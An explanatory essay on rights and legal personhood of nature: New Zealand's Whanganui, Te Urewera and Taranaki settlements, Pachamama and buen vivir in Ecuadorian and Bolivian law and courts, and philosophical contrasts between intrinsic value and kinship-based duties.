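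The river's representatives have more power over where a farmer installs a pump than over the water he takes. He may need Te Pou Tupua's consent to fix an intake to a part of the bed that Te Awa Tupua owns, because the statute treats using the bed and using the water differently. He does not need that consent if he can reach the stream from his own land. This is an odd result for a law based on the river being indivisible, and it probably reflects what the Crown was prepared to negotiate more than anyone's idea of a river.

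Existing users have even more protection, because the transfer of the riverbed left in place their consents and lawful structures, along with the rights of state-owned and partly state-owned companies. The diversion of the headwaters can therefore continue under its existing authorisations, even though the Crown acknowledges in the same statute that Whanganui iwi consider it contrary to their tikanga and that it remains a significant grievance.

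### What the laws have done so far

The clearest changes are in who holds and manages the land, and they went furthest at Te Urewera. Ruru points out that it was the first national park to be permanently removed from New Zealand's national parks legislation. Te Urewera's board may "consider and give expression to" Tūhoe concepts of management, including rāhui and tapu. The closure at Pukerua Bay depended on residents accepting it, whereas the board can use its legal power to control access when it closes an area of Te Urewera. Many of the everyday rules are similar to those in national parks, and people still need a permit to take a plant, hunt or build a road.

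Tūhoe's chief executive and the Director-General of Conservation, who heads the government's conservation department, manage Te Urewera together, and each must contribute half of the board's budgeted costs unless they agree on another split. The board's authority has limits, and Ruru notes that mining authorised under the Crown Minerals Act doesn't need its permission. However, the Te Urewera Act treats the land as if it were on the list of places where the Crown Minerals Act heavily restricts mining. Ruru was writing within months of the Te Urewera Act, so her favourable assessment is of what the law made possible, not of how the board has used it.

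Evidence from the Whanganui is better, but there isn't much of it. Four years after the statute passed, Emily Ireland found that nobody had yet studied its practical effects. For *Legal personhood of the Whanganui Awa* (2021), she interviewed business owners, planning consultants, public planners and people from Crown bodies, and examined consent documents, to learn whether the statute had changed planning. One of the documents includes an assessment of how a proposal fits the four values. Her dissertation lists substantive changes to decision-making, along with constraints on applying the statute and tension with the ordinary planning process. Having to write such an assessment may change how applicants plan, or only what they write in their applications. Finding out which would require comparing similar applications from before and after 2017, preferably including some that councils refused.

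Later research has concentrated on new ways of working. In *Beyond legal personhood for the Whanganui River*, Cribb, Macpherson and Borchgrevink (2024) examined the redevelopment of the port at Whanganui and the work of Te Kōpuka. They think most writing about the river pays too much attention to personhood and that other changes matter more: the central role of kawa (Māori law based on values), the new institutions, and the transfer of authority to hapū and local communities. Together, they say, these amount to a "paradigm shift" in how people govern the river. This claim is about how people make decisions, so it could be true even if the water were no cleaner. It also fits the statute, since section 14 gives little guidance on its own. If they are right, countries that adopt legal personhood without the institutions will leave out the more useful part.

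Money is one of the practical constraints. The Crown paid into Te Korotete, a fund to support the river's health and well-being, and Te Pou Tupua must give out that contribution through competitive grants. It can pay for its own work from the fund only with the income on the Crown's contribution or with money from elsewhere. This matters because a right to take part in hearings is of little use to people who can't afford to prepare for them, which had been a common problem for Māori under the general law.

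The Taranaki law came into force in February 2025, so it is too early to judge. The names Egmont National Park and Mount Egmont have lost their official status. The mountain now owns the land, but Parliament declared the land a national park again in the same section of the law that transferred it. The Director-General still runs the park from day to day, consistently with the mountain's status and values. The Crown keeps the surfaced tracks, its own buildings and most of the liabilities. Te Tōpuni Kōkōrangi oversees the drafting of the management plan and decides with the minister on concessions (permits for activities such as commercial guiding).

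The Taranaki statute is weaker than each of the earlier laws in one respect, but firmer on mining. Whanganui decision-makers must take the river's status into account, while officials working under other laws in and around the Taranaki park "may" consider the mountain's. Tūhoe appoint most of the Te Urewera board, but the Taranaki iwi appoint only half of theirs. If a future government lifted the existing ban on mining, extracting the minerals that the mountain owns would still require written permission from Te Tōpuni Kōkōrangi.

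### When the planning law changes underneath

The Whanganui settlement is closely tied to the Resource Management Act, which Parliament replaced in September 2026. The settlement's section 15 sets two strengths of duty for decisions made under listed laws, and the listed law for planning decisions is the old Act. The "affected person" rule, the trustees' right to a hearing and a special register of hearing commissioners who know the river also use the old Act's procedures. The Taranaki statute has a similar affected-person rule and hearing rights.

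Parliament has updated the list before, adding one entry through the Fast-track Approvals Act in December 2024 and another through a law on water services in August 2025. Because of the new duty to uphold Treaty settlements, the river's legal status doesn't disappear with the old Act. But if the new system requires fewer consents, people will have to give the river particular regard less often, even if the wording carries over exactly.

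A less obvious weakness is that officials must apply the river's values consistently with the purpose of the Act they are working under. Because the new planning laws have narrower goals, an official could formally uphold the settlement while having less room to act on it. Whether this happens will depend on the regional plans and on how the courts read the duty to uphold settlements. Either way, the requirement means a later Parliament can weaken the river's position without amending the river's own statute.

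### Authority and ownership

Supporters say these laws returned authority that the Crown should never have taken. Pita Sharples, then Minister of Māori Affairs, told Parliament that the Te Urewera settlement was "a profound alternative to the human presumption of sovereignty over the natural world". He also said that it restored Tūhoe to their role as kaitiaki. Cribb and colleagues see some overlap between the Whanganui statute and the rights of nature movement, which seeks legal rights for natural entities. But they argue that the statute mainly recognises Indigenous rights and the authority of Indigenous law. On this view, legal personhood is a means of letting Indigenous law guide decisions about the river.

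Critics answer that the Crown made the land its own owner instead of returning it to the people it had taken it from. Personhood let ministers settle the claims without breaking their policy on conservation land, and earlier "returns" give reason for suspicion. The return of Taranaki in 1978 ended immediately. A 1998 settlement offered the Ngāi Tahu iwi title to Aoraki/Mount Cook, the country's highest mountain, for seven days, after which they were to give it to the nation. Ngāi Tahu had not taken up the offer when Ruru wrote in 2014.

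The objection about title is weaker than it looks for Te Urewera. If the forest is kin, owning it was perhaps never the right relationship. Ngāi Tūhoe's own account, *Governance of Te Urewera*, presents the forest as owning itself, with the board speaking for it. The Crown no longer owns the land, nobody can sell it except under narrow exceptions, and Tūhoe appoint most of the people who make decisions about it. A tribe with ordinary title could sell or mortgage the land, but it isn't clear that many Tūhoe would want to.

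For the Whanganui the objection is much stronger. The iwi spent decades in court over who owned the riverbed, so it is hard to argue that title did not matter to them. They now have half the say in choosing who speaks for the river. The river owns part of its bed but cannot refuse to let anyone take its water. Parliament could have given the same legal person a veto over new water takes and chose not to, so personhood did not cause this outcome. In the settlement, the Crown acknowledged that the iwi's approach represented "significant compromise and generosity of spirit".

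## What do Pachamama and buen vivir mean, and what have Ecuador and Bolivia done with them?

Pachamama is a living earth being in Andean traditions, usually translated as Mother Earth. Ecuador's 2008 constitution gave rights to nature as a whole, under the name "Nature, or Pachamama", whereas New Zealand gave legal status to three named places. Bolivia passed a law on the rights of Mother Earth in 2010. Ecuador and Bolivia also adopted the goal of living well, which they call buen vivir and vivir bien respectively. Much of the most detailed description of how people deal with Pachamama comes from farming villages in southern Peru, where the constitution doesn't give nature rights and she is mainly someone people feed.

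### Feeding the earth

The anthropologist Catherine Allen has been visiting Sonqo, a Quechua-speaking community of about 300 potato farmers and herders, since 1975. Allen (2019) recounts in *Righting Imbalance* that her friend Luis Gutiérrez taught her to share coca leaves with the powerful places around the village, called tirakuna or "earth beings", and told her that people do this for their well-being. Villagers call the earth beings "those who nurture us", using a word that also applies to shepherds and parents. The earth beings keep people, crops and animals alive, and in return they expect alcohol and the smell of coca and cooked food. Farmers feed Pachamama in the same way. If these beings go hungry, they withdraw their life-giving force and may consume that of the villagers, who fall ill.

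This kinship duty comes from shared place and long reciprocity more than from descent. The community, or ayllu, includes people, earth beings, crops, animals and houses, and is held together by ayni, or reciprocity. If Luis works in Serafeo's field today, Serafeo owes him a day's work. One of them is always in debt to the other, and the debt keeps the relationship going. This obligation can be a burden. Some villagers try to pay cash instead, which annoys their neighbours, and some who move to the city are relieved to escape it. Ayni also covers trading insults. Allen therefore warns against describing Andean life as harmony with nature. People in Sonqo think the world is always slightly out of balance and that everyone, human or not, has to keep correcting it.

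Mountains, or apus, are more difficult persons. Przytomska-La Civita (2019) describes in *Apus* how her guide told her to make an offering to them before she could begin fieldwork among the Q'eros, another Quechua-speaking people in Peru. He compared this to knocking on someone's door and bringing the host a gift. The Q'eros told her that apus are like people but are not people. Apus marry, quarrel and take lovers. A shaman elsewhere in the Andes said that the apu she had married was jealous of her human husband and took him away from her. Przytomska-La Civita concludes that relations with apus involve predation as well as reciprocity, so one side may take life from the other without giving anything back. She also heard people speak of pachamamas in the plural, as earth-persons, which fits poorly with the idea of a single mother who is the whole planet.

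Obligations to a mountain can become political. In December 2006 more than 1,000 peasants gathered in the main square of Cuzco to oppose a mining concession on Sinakara, a peak in the range dominated by the mountain Ausangate. The Peruvian anthropologist Marisol de la Cadena and her friend Nazario Turpo joined the protest for different reasons, which she describes in *Cosmopolítica indígena en los Andes* (2020), a translation of her 2010 essay. She thought the mine would destroy the pasture that local families depended on. He agreed, but said that Ausangate would not allow a mine, would be angry and might kill people. The local mayor first told her that a mine would put off tourists. He then added that mountains demand respect, that unexplained accidents happen when they don't get it, and that as mayor he had to prevent accidents, whatever the cause.

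Turpo acted partly out of prudence, since he was trying to stop a powerful neighbour from killing people. The English phrase "Mother Earth" leaves most of this out. Tănăsescu (2022), in *Understanding the Rights of Nature*, objects that the phrase turns a capricious world into a nurturing woman, which suits governments that want to present oil and minerals as her gifts. The claim about governments is rather speculative, but the ethnography supports the first claim well. Nobody in Sonqo or among the Q'eros seems to assume that the earth will be kind to them whatever they do.

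### How old is buen vivir?

Buen vivir translates sumak kawsay, a phrase in Kichwa, the Ecuadorian name for the country's varieties of Quechua. Vivir bien translates the Aymara suma qamaña. Politicians present both as ancient Indigenous philosophies, but critics say intellectuals and aid agencies put them together quite recently.

The critics have good linguistic evidence. In Sonqo, Allen often heard allin kawsay, meaning a whole and healthy life, but never sumaq kawsay. Sumaq is a superlative, suitable for a delicious meal, and she suspects that it sounded excessive to people as poor as her hosts, who had lost six of their twelve children. *El "vivir bien" (suma qamaña / sumaq kawsay) en Bolivia* (Arnold, Zeballos and Fabbri 2019) draws on interviews with people who had shaped or criticised the Bolivian version. The Aymara linguist Juan de Dios Yapita did not know suma qamaña as a family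 expression. In his region the verb qamaña means to stay somewhere briefly, and a related noun means a person with many possessions, which fits poorly with the phrase's use as a slogan against materialism. In the Yungas valleys, according to the anthropologist Alison Spedding, the verb means staying at home, and people say it with pity or contempt.

Other Aymara speakers did grow up with the phrase. Fernando Huanacuni, then Bolivia's foreign minister, remembered it in his grandmother's advice. The sociologist Simón Yampara, who did much to spread the concept, said it wasn't an everyday expression where he was born, but elders used it at weddings when they told a couple how to live together. Yampara later worked on the concept with the writer Javier Medina and the German aid agency GTZ, and he thinks "vivir bien" loses the concept's essence. So Aymara speakers in some places did use the phrase,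 and it has since grown from advice to newlyweds into a principle of the state.

When it became a political idea is a separate question. Hidalgo-Capitán and Cubillo-Guevara (2021), in *El nacimiento del sumak kawsay como alternativa al desarrollo*, date sumak kawsay as an alternative to development to 1992 and the Amazanga Plan, written by an Indigenous organisation in Pastaza, in the Ecuadorian Amazon. About 2,000 people from the province had marched to Quito that April and won legal title to 1,115,574 hectares. The plan was for managing this land, and the organisation's leaders told its authors to think 100 or 200 years ahead. A fire and later raids destroyed most of the organisation's archive, and the researchers eventually found a copy in Denmark. They accept that Andean speakers had used the phrase before, with other meanings. (One man in the Amazonian community of Sarayaku later defined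 it as eating, drinking and making love.)

Foreign organisations paid for much of this work, and critics take this as a sign that the concept came from outside. Swedish aid and Oxfam America funded the plan, although César Cerda, who helped write it, says its content came almost entirely from the communities. The funding may have affected which ideas reached print, but it doesn't show who thought of them. In *Reconstituting Suma Qamaña*, Chambi proposes an earlier and different origin for the Bolivian concept. On this account, Aymara thinkers who had moved to the city in the 1970s and 1980s conceived suma qamaña as an anti-colonial idea of well-being. Chambi looks for it today among the prosperous Aymara traders of El Alto rather than the anti-market villagers described in official speeches.

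In an earlier article, *Deconstruction and Genealogy of Latin American Good Living (Buen Vivir)*, Hidalgo-Capitán and Cubillo-Guevara (2017) write that the original Amazonian idea made no reference to Pachamama. Andean intellectuals added her when they took up the phrase in the 1990s, so the pairing in Ecuador's constitution is more recent than either idea.

The criticism that buen vivir is a recent construction seems right about the political programme. It is much weaker against the duties themselves, because people fed the earth long before anyone wrote a plan about it. Przytomska-La Civita quotes a sermon of 1648 in which a priest scolds an Andean listener for placing his hope in a stone that cannot see or hear him, which suggests that such customs existed at the time.

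### Three versions of one phrase

Members of Ecuador's constitutional assembly linked to Pachakutik, the Indigenous party, proposed including sumak kawsay in the constitution. According to Hidalgo-Capitán and Cubillo-Guevara, the governing party accepted because it thought the term had almost no meaning yet and the assembly could give it one. Three groups then interpreted it in different ways.

For Indigenous intellectuals, buen vivir means recovering an identity that colonisation damaged, and it requires a plurinational state, in which Indigenous nations govern themselves. Mónica Chuji, an Amazonian leader and former member of the assembly quoted in *Le buen vivir et le sumak kawsay* (Cliche 2025), called it part of such a state and an alternative to the catastrophe of capitalism. Socialists in and around the two governments took buen vivir to mean greater equality, which the state would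 deliver, using oil and mining revenue until the economy changed. A third group, mostly ecologists and critics of development, wanted each community to define living well for itself, within limits set by the rights of nature.

The alliance did not last. Socialists called the Indigenous version infantile, and their opponents called them senile developmentalists. A minister could approve an oil field in the name of buen vivir while protesters invoked it to oppose the same field, and each would be faithful to one of the versions. A developer who listed "buen vivir" among an AI system's principles without saying whose version was meant would create the same ambiguity.

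### Articles 71 to 74

Ecuador's constitution says much more about nature's rights than about what Pachamama is. Article 71 gives "Nature, or Pachamama" a right to respect for its existence and for the maintenance and regeneration of its life cycles. Any person, community, people or nation can demand that the authorities enforce this right. The claimant need not be Ecuadorian, as Tănăsescu points out, so a tourist has the same standing as a villager. This generous rule also removes the relationship that made the duty belong to particular people. In Sonqo, for example, people owe food to the places that raised them.

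Article 72 gives nature a right to restoration, separate from any duty to compensate people. If an oil company pollutes a river and pays the fishermen for their losses, it must still clean up the river. Article 73 requires the state to take precautions against activities that could drive species extinct, destroy ecosystems or permanently alter natural cycles. Article 74 gives people a right to benefit from the environment so that they can live well.

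Restoration is hard to define because somebody has to choose the condition to which nature should return. Tănăsescu imagines an old coal pit that has become a refuge for birds. If a company damages it, should the company restore the pit, the landscape before mining, or the landscape before colonists enclosed it? He thinks restoration closer to Indigenous thought would aim to recover exchanges between people and a place rather than a fixed list of species. On that view, removing the machinery from a mountain would presumably not be enough if the herders could no longer live there and make their offerings.

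Other articles limit the effect of these four. The state controls minerals and energy, and Indigenous peoples have rights to their territories but no veto over extraction in them. The constitution also leaves it largely to the state to reconcile conflicting rights. Tănăsescu, who traces the drafting mainly to Western legal and religious thought, concludes that the text lets the state apply nature's rights selectively. Allen has a related worry about what nature means in Ecuador's national plan for buen vivir, which defined it as "the space in which life is realized". It is hard to see how people could owe food to nature if it is only a space.

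### Bolivia's two laws

Bolivia's 2009 constitution lists suma qamaña among the state's ethical principles, and Albó, in *Suma qamaña = convivir bien. ¿Cómo medirlo?*, also finds vivir bien in its articles on education and the economy. Unlike Ecuador's constitution, Bolivia's gives nature no rights. An ordinary law, the Law of the Rights of Mother Earth of December 2010, recognises Mother Earth's rights to life, diversity of life, water, clean air, balance, restoration and freedom from contamination. President Evo Morales, an Aymara, used "Mother Earth" and "Pachamama" interchangeably in his speeches, but Tănăsescu notes that the word Pachamama doesn't appear in the law, which mentions only once that Indigenous peoples hold Mother Earth sacred. The law also provided for an ombudsman for Mother Earth, but a decade later no government had set up the office.

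The Framework Law of Mother Earth and Integral Development for Living Well followed in October 2012. It was meant to put the short law of 2010 into practice, and it created an authority for climate policy. But it also made "integral development" a route to living well and regulated mining and oil extraction instead of ending them. Two of the main Indigenous organisations, CONAMAQ from the highlands and CIDOB from the lowlands, rejected it for that reason, because their original complaint had been with development itself.

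### What happened in court

Ecuadorians have used their articles far more than Bolivians have used their laws. Kauffman (2024), in *Global Patterns and Trends in Rights of Nature Legal Provisions*, counted 85 court rulings on the rights of nature in Latin America up to August 2023, 58 of them from Ecuador.

The first well-known success concerned the Vilcabamba River in southern Ecuador. The provincial government of Loja had widened a road beside the river without an environmental impact study and dumped the rock and soil into the water. The river then flooded land downstream. Two American residents who owned some of that land, Richard Wheeler and Eleanor Huddle, sued on behalf of nature. A lower court dismissed the case, but the provincial court reversed the dismissal on 30 March 2011.

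The judges reasoned that damage to nature affects future generations too, so courts should act on a probable risk without waiting for proof. They required the provincial government to show that its road works were harmless, rather than the plaintiffs to show harm. The province argued that people needed the road. The court answered that nobody was asking it to abandon the road, only to build it without violating the river's rights. The court ordered a clean-up plan, environmental permits and a public apology.

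The province did little of the clean-up at first, and in 2012 the plaintiffs asked the Constitutional Court to enforce the ruling. The Vilcabamba case shows how much Article 71 depends on who is willing and able to sue. The case reached court because two landowners had flooded fields and enough money for a lawsuit, and nobody had to claim kinship with the river. A river with poorer neighbours would have had worse prospects, though that is no reason to think the ruling was wrong.

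The Los Cedros ruling of November 2021 was much stronger. Los Cedros is a cloud forest reserve in the north-west, where the critically endangered brown-headed spider monkey lives alongside many species found almost nowhere else. The government had granted the state mining company concessions over about two-thirds of the reserve, and the company was exploring with a Canadian partner. The municipality of Cotacachi sued. A provincial court found that the authorities had failed to consult local people, and the Constitutional Court then took up the case to decide what nature's rights required.

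Under Article 73, the court first asked whether mining might cause serious and irreversible harm. It found that mining might, because some species with very small ranges could become extinct. It then found that scientists could not settle how likely this was, and held that the state had to protect the forest despite the uncertainty. The authorities had let exploration begin without the studies they needed. The court also found violations of people's rights to water and to environmental consultation. It cancelled the environmental and water permits and banned mining in the reserve, and the companies stopped work there.

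The court based its judgment on nature's intrinsic value, not on kinship, so it could protect the monkeys without deciding whether the forest was anyone's relative. The distinction made little difference to the forest, but it might matter more if people who consider a place their relative wanted to hunt or farm there and an outsider sued to stop them.

Kauffman is optimistic about this line of rulings. He writes that since 2019 the Constitutional Court has turned a vague idea into specific standards, and that an environmental permit no longer proves that a project respects nature's rights. Courts have cancelled mining concessions and ordered violators to pay for restoration. His data on Ecuador include 48 initiatives that succeeded and 16 that failed or were overturned. One failure was a challenge to Mirador, a huge open-pit copper mine in the Cordillera del Cóndor. In 2013 a judge treated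 the mine as the public interest and the plaintiffs' wish to protect nature as a private one, and production began in 2019. The government has also invoked nature's rights itself. It did so in 2011 when it sent soldiers to destroy the machinery of unlicensed gold miners, while it was inviting large companies to mine elsewhere. This is fairly good evidence for Tănăsescu's point about selective use, at least before the Constitutional Court became more active.

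### Oil under Yasuní and a road through TIPNIS

Tănăsescu and Allen both report that Ecuador and Bolivia expanded mining and oil or gas extraction considerably after recognising nature's rights. Both countries were poor and had few other exports, which gave them strong reasons to expand, and the socialist version of buen vivir openly relied on extraction. Two conflicts tested how far the other versions could limit it.

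Yasuní National Park, in the Ecuadorian Amazon, lies above large oil reserves and is home to Waorani communities and to the Tagaeri and Taromenane, who live in voluntary isolation. In 2007 President Rafael Correa offered to leave one group of fields untouched if other countries paid Ecuador $3.6 billion, about half of what the oil would earn. They paid very little. Correa gave up in 2013, and the National Assembly used a national-interest exception in the constitution to allow drilling in the park. Campaigners collected signatures for a referendum, the electoral authorities rejected many of them, and the question took almost ten years to reach voters.

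On 20 August 2023, about 59 per cent voted to keep the oil of this area, Block 43, in the ground indefinitely. The Constitutional Court had given the state a year to withdraw if the vote went that way. The government closed the first well just after the deadline, in August 2024, and announced a schedule that runs to about 2029. By August 2025 it had closed about ten of some 247 wells, and the rest of the field was still producing. In March 2025 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights published a judgment on the peoples in isolation that also ordered Ecuador to carry out the vote. The referendum stopped plans for new drilling in the block, but a government that depends on oil money can comply slowly for years, and voters have no easy way to speed it up, even with Pachamama's rights in the constitution.

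In Bolivia the conflict was over a highway that Morales's government planned to build with a Brazilian loan. It would cross the Isiboro Sécure National Park and Indigenous Territory (TIPNIS), which belongs to the Moxeño-Trinitario, Yuracaré and Chimane peoples. In August 2011, eight months after the Law of the Rights of Mother Earth, Indigenous opponents set out to march to La Paz. Police broke up the march with tear gas and beatings in September. This caused such anger that Morales suspended the project, and in October the legislature banned any highway through the park. The government consulted the communities in 2012 and said that most wanted the road, but church and human rights observers disputed how it had run the consultation. The legislature lifted the ban in 2017.

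The dispute over the TIPNIS road divided Indigenous people as well as setting some of them against the state. Many of the road's supporters were coca growers, mostly Quechua and Aymara migrants from the highlands, who had settled in the south of the park and wanted to reach markets. They came from the traditions that honour Pachamama, and the president who promoted her rights had been their union leader. But the forest was home to other peoples. A general duty to the earth could not settle the dispute, because each side could claim to be living well. A rule based on kinship with this particular forest and its rivers would at least have identified the people whose answer should carry most weight.

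### Since 2025

On 16 November 2025, President Daniel Noboa asked Ecuadorians to call a constituent assembly to replace the 2008 constitution, which he argued made it too hard to fight crime and attract investment. He had merged the environment ministry into the ministry of energy and mines earlier that year, and Indigenous and environmental organisations feared that a new constitution would drop or weaken the rights of nature. Around 62 per cent voted no, which left Articles 71 to 74 as they were. Voters rejected three other proposals on the same day, including one to allow foreign military bases, so they were probably judging Noboa at least as much as Pachamama. An ordinary majority in the legislature still cannot undo those articles or the Los Cedros precedent.

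Bolivia's protections are easier to undo, because an ordinary law can repeal the laws of 2010 and 2012. Morales's Movement for Socialism, the party that wrote them, collapsed in the August 2025 elections after almost two decades of nearly unbroken rule. Rodrigo Paz, a centrist, became president that November. He inherited both laws, a constitution that still names suma qamaña, and an economy short of dollars and fuel.

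## How does a duty to a relative differ from respect for nature's intrinsic value?

Ecuador's Constitutional Court protected the Los Cedros forest on the ground that nature has intrinsic value. The farmers of Sonqo feed the surrounding hills because the hills nurture them. People with either attitude would refuse to treat a forest or a hill as mere raw material, and they would be allies in most disputes. They differ over who has the duty, whether anyone can release them from it, and whether benefits to one place can make up for harm to another.

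### Three senses of "intrinsic value"

In *The Varieties of Intrinsic Value*, O'Neill (1992) says the term "intrinsic value" has at least three meanings. A thing may matter as an end, not only as a means to something else. It may have value purely because of what it is like in itself, regardless of its relations to other things, which is how the philosopher G. E. Moore used the term. Or it may have value whether or not anybody values it, which philosophers call objective value.

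An environmental ethic requires only that nature be valuable as an end. Writers often assume that this value must also be objective, because they confuse the source of value with the things that have it. Even if all value comes from human attitudes, people can want rainforests to exist after humans have died out, so a forest can still matter as an end.

Moore's sense causes a different confusion, because people can value something as an end even when its value isn't intrinsic in that sense. The naturalist John Muir opposed damming the Hetch Hetchy valley in California because he thought wild mountain parks should bear no marks of human work. Being free of human marks is a relation to humans, so this value isn't intrinsic in Moore's sense, but Muir clearly wasn't treating the valley as a tool. Kinship is also a relation, so value that rests on it can't be intrinsic in Moore's sense, but a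 person can still value a river as an end because it is an ancestor.

O'Neill believes in objective goods. Mild winters, for example, are good for greenfly whether or not gardeners like them. Ecosystems and colonies also have goods of their own, and what is good for an ant colony may kill most of the ants. But a gardener who knows what is good for greenfly has no duty to provide it, and nobody has a duty to provide what is good for the AIDS virus. So even if a river can flourish, it doesn't follow that anyone ought to help it flourish. O'Neill considers whether a duty to maximise the total of all such goods could supply the obligation, but rejects the idea because a virus's good shouldn't count even slightly. He prefers a comparison with friendship. Good friends care about each other for their own sake, and having such friends is also part of a good human life. Caring about nature for its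 own sake may be part of one too, though O'Neill admits that this still needs a detailed defence.

### Rolston, Callicott and Taylor

The American philosopher Holmes Rolston III developed one of the best-known accounts of why people have duties to nature. He argued, most fully in *Environmental Ethics* (1988), that nature had value long before any human could notice it. On this view, a tree that seals a wound in its bark is defending a good of its own. Species have value as forms of life that continue over millions of years, and ecosystems have what Rolston calls systemic value because they keep producing organisms and species. People have duties to protect all of these simply because they are valuable, and protecting a species or ecosystem may require sacrificing individual organisms. For example, Rolston defended shooting feral goats on San Clemente Island, off California, to save a few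 endangered plants.

J. Baird Callicott developed the land ethic of the forester Aldo Leopold, who in 1949 judged conduct by whether it helps keep the biotic community whole, stable and beautiful. Callicott takes from David Hume and Charles Darwin the idea that morality grew out of the feelings that hold communities together. He argues that these feelings can extend to soils, waters, plants and animals because ecology shows that they belong to our community. He thinks value requires a valuer, but that people can value nature as an end. (O'Neill points out that Callicott and Taylor both distinguish "inherent" from "intrinsic" value but give the two terms opposite meanings.) Critics feared that the land ethic would sacrifice individuals, including people, for the good of the whole. Callicott later answered that duties to closer and older communities, such as a family, come first unless a much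 stronger interest is at stake elsewhere.

Paul Taylor's *Respect for Nature* (1986) argues that each individual organism is a "teleological centre of life", which pursues its own good in its own way, and that humans are not inherently superior to other organisms. A person who accepts this will not harm wild organisms, interfere with their freedom or deceive animals as a trapper does, and will make amends for past wrongs. When human interests conflict with theirs, Taylor's priority rules prevent trivial human wants from overriding another organism's basic needs. A river has no moral standing of its own in this theory, though every organism living in it does. Kramm, in *A Tale of Two (and More) Models of Rights of Nature*, doubts that an ecosystem can be said to pursue a goal at all.

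Kramm also borrows a distinction that helps explain why these theories recommend different conduct. "Moorean" intrinsic value belongs to states of affairs, such as a river running clear, while "Kantian" intrinsic value belongs to beings whom we must respect and treat as ends. The natural response to a valuable state of affairs is to bring about as much of it as possible, whereas respect for a being mostly limits what people may do to it. Taylor's theory is Kantian in this sense, and kinship is too in many ways.

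### Duties that come from a relationship

In *Time as Kinship* (2021), the Potawatomi philosopher Kyle Whyte defines kinship by responsibility rather than descent. Relatives are those who take care of one another. One of his examples is a mentor and a student at work. Their relationship works only if it has qualities such as reciprocity, consent and trust, which take time to develop. A mentor can't gain a student's trust just by deciding that trust is important. In an interview with Resilience, Whyte says that every society has some degree of kinship.

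John Miller, a Métis philosopher, gives a more formal version in the American Philosophical Association's *APA Studies on Native American and Indigenous Philosophy* (2024). He builds on wahkootowin, a Cree and Métis term that he translates as kinship. Kinship duties are always owed to someone in particular, unlike a duty to "reduce suffering", which gives everyone the same reason to act. If Miller has a duty not to harm his sister, he owes it to her and not to their parents, even though they would be glad he kept it. He interprets kinship as "mutuality of being", a phrase from the anthropologist Marshall Sahlins. On this view, another being is Miller's kin if he depends on it to exist, or if nobody could fully understand who he is without reference to it.

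Miller defends this against two Western theories that also treat duties as something people owe to one another. Stephen Darwall holds, roughly, that one person owes something to another only if the other has the standing to hold them to account. A river isn't capable of anything like resentment, though orcas may be. T. M. Scanlon would let a human trustee object on behalf of a being that can't. Miller replies that on this model nobody would owe the river anything if there were no other humans to speak for it. He doesn't object to human advocates, who remind people of their duties. But his argument implies that an office such as Te Pou Tupua, which speaks for the Whanganui River, can at most voice a duty that already existed.

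In the same journal, the Sámi philosopher Áila Kel Katajamäki O'Loughlin extends the account to stones. Sámi people leave gifts at certain rocks, called siedis, to thank the land for what it has given them. Not every rock is a siedi, and O'Loughlin doesn't want outsiders to copy the custom, because they would be attending to somebody else's relatives. She recognises one universal wrong, breaking reciprocity by exploiting or subjugating others, but many ways of doing right, which people have to learn where they live. Practice matters so much in the kinship account because someone who has never dealt with a place can't deduce what they owe it.

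O'Loughlin also says that rocks have duties to people, although humans can't know exactly what they are. She thinks rocks have always fulfilled these duties, because without the earth nobody would be alive to give thanks. This is hard to accept as a duty in the ordinary sense, since a rock apparently could not fail to fulfill it. It makes more sense as a reason for gratitude. The Ojibwe masters of the animals, who can withhold game from a cruel hunter, are much closer to partners with obligations of their own.

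People can also form new ties of this kind. A contributor to the same journal reports that Deloria thought groups consecrate land by putting down roots in it and entering into relationships with those who share it. Miller, who grew up on Ktunaxa land in western Canada, similarly describes how his more pressing obligations shifted to Songhees and Esquimalt territory when he moved there.

This account combines the work of several thinkers, and few communities would recognise all of it. Callicott (2000), in *The Indigenous World or Many Indigenous Worlds?*, complained that Hester, Cheney and two others had made claims about universal Indigenous values without evidence. Miller says that he offers one Métis person's interpretation. With that caution, the main differences are these:

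| | Rolston | Callicott | Taylor | Kinship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the duty | Value that exists without people | Membership of a shared community | The good of each organism | A relationship and its history |
| Who has it | Everyone | Everyone, but closer communities usually come first | Everyone | Particular relatives; others must respect the relationship |
| What it covers | Organisms, species, ecosystems | The biotic community and its members | Individual living things | Any relative, including water and stone |
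| Does the other side owe anything? | No | No | No | Yes |
| In a conflict | Species and ecosystems can outrank individuals | Closer ties first, unless a stronger interest is at stake | Fixed rules of priority | Depends on custom, consent and what each owes the other |

None of the four accounts requires sentience, so a sentientist would reject them all. Callicott comes closest to kinship, because he too bases duties on community and ranks them by closeness. But Whyte has argued against merging the land ethic with Indigenous ethics. According to LibreTexts' *Indigenist Ethics and Land Ethic*, one of his reasons is that Leopold described ethics as gradually widening from individuals to society and finally to land, whereas many Indigenous peoples say that they had duties to the land from the start and that colonisation disrupted those duties.

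Feminist philosophers of care also begin with the relationships in a particular situation, as Whyte and Cuomo (2020) explain in *Ethics of Care in Environmental Ethics*, so the contrast isn't simply between Indigenous and Western thought. Whyte and Cuomo note that Leopold and other famous defenders of nature seem to have neglected caring for other people as a way of caring for nature.

### Three rivers

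Suppose engineers propose a diversion that would harm river A by 1 unit and help rivers B and C by 1 unit each. The units might measure fish, flow or general health, and for now everybody accepts the measurements. If all that matters is the total, the diversion is a good idea:

−1 + 1 + 1 = +1

The descendants of river A have a duty to it that nobody else has. One way to represent this is to let each group give its own river a weight of, say, 3 instead of 1. The descendants of A then get (3 × −1) + 1 + 1 = −1 and oppose the diversion. The descendants of B get −1 + (3 × 1) + 1 = +3 and support it, as do those of C. The weights correctly reflect that people can accept the same facts and still have different duties.

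Weights also fail to capture much of a duty to a relative. If the descendants of A give their river a weight of *w* and the diversion helps *n* other rivers, their total is *n* − *w*. With a weight of 3, they would have to approve the diversion once it helped four rivers. A larger weight only raises the number of rivers required. With an infinite weight, no number would be enough, but then they could never accept the slightest harm to A, and would have to refuse a neighbour a bucket of water in a drought. Kinship duties usually permit a lot of ordinary use but forbid some things whatever the benefit, and custom determines which.

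The weighted sums also leave out consent. In one version of the story, the descendants of A agree to lend water for three dry years, and B's people promise to restore A's wetlands afterwards. In another, B's people dig the canal without asking. The effects on the rivers, and therefore the sums, might be the same in both versions, but only the second wrongs the descendants of A.

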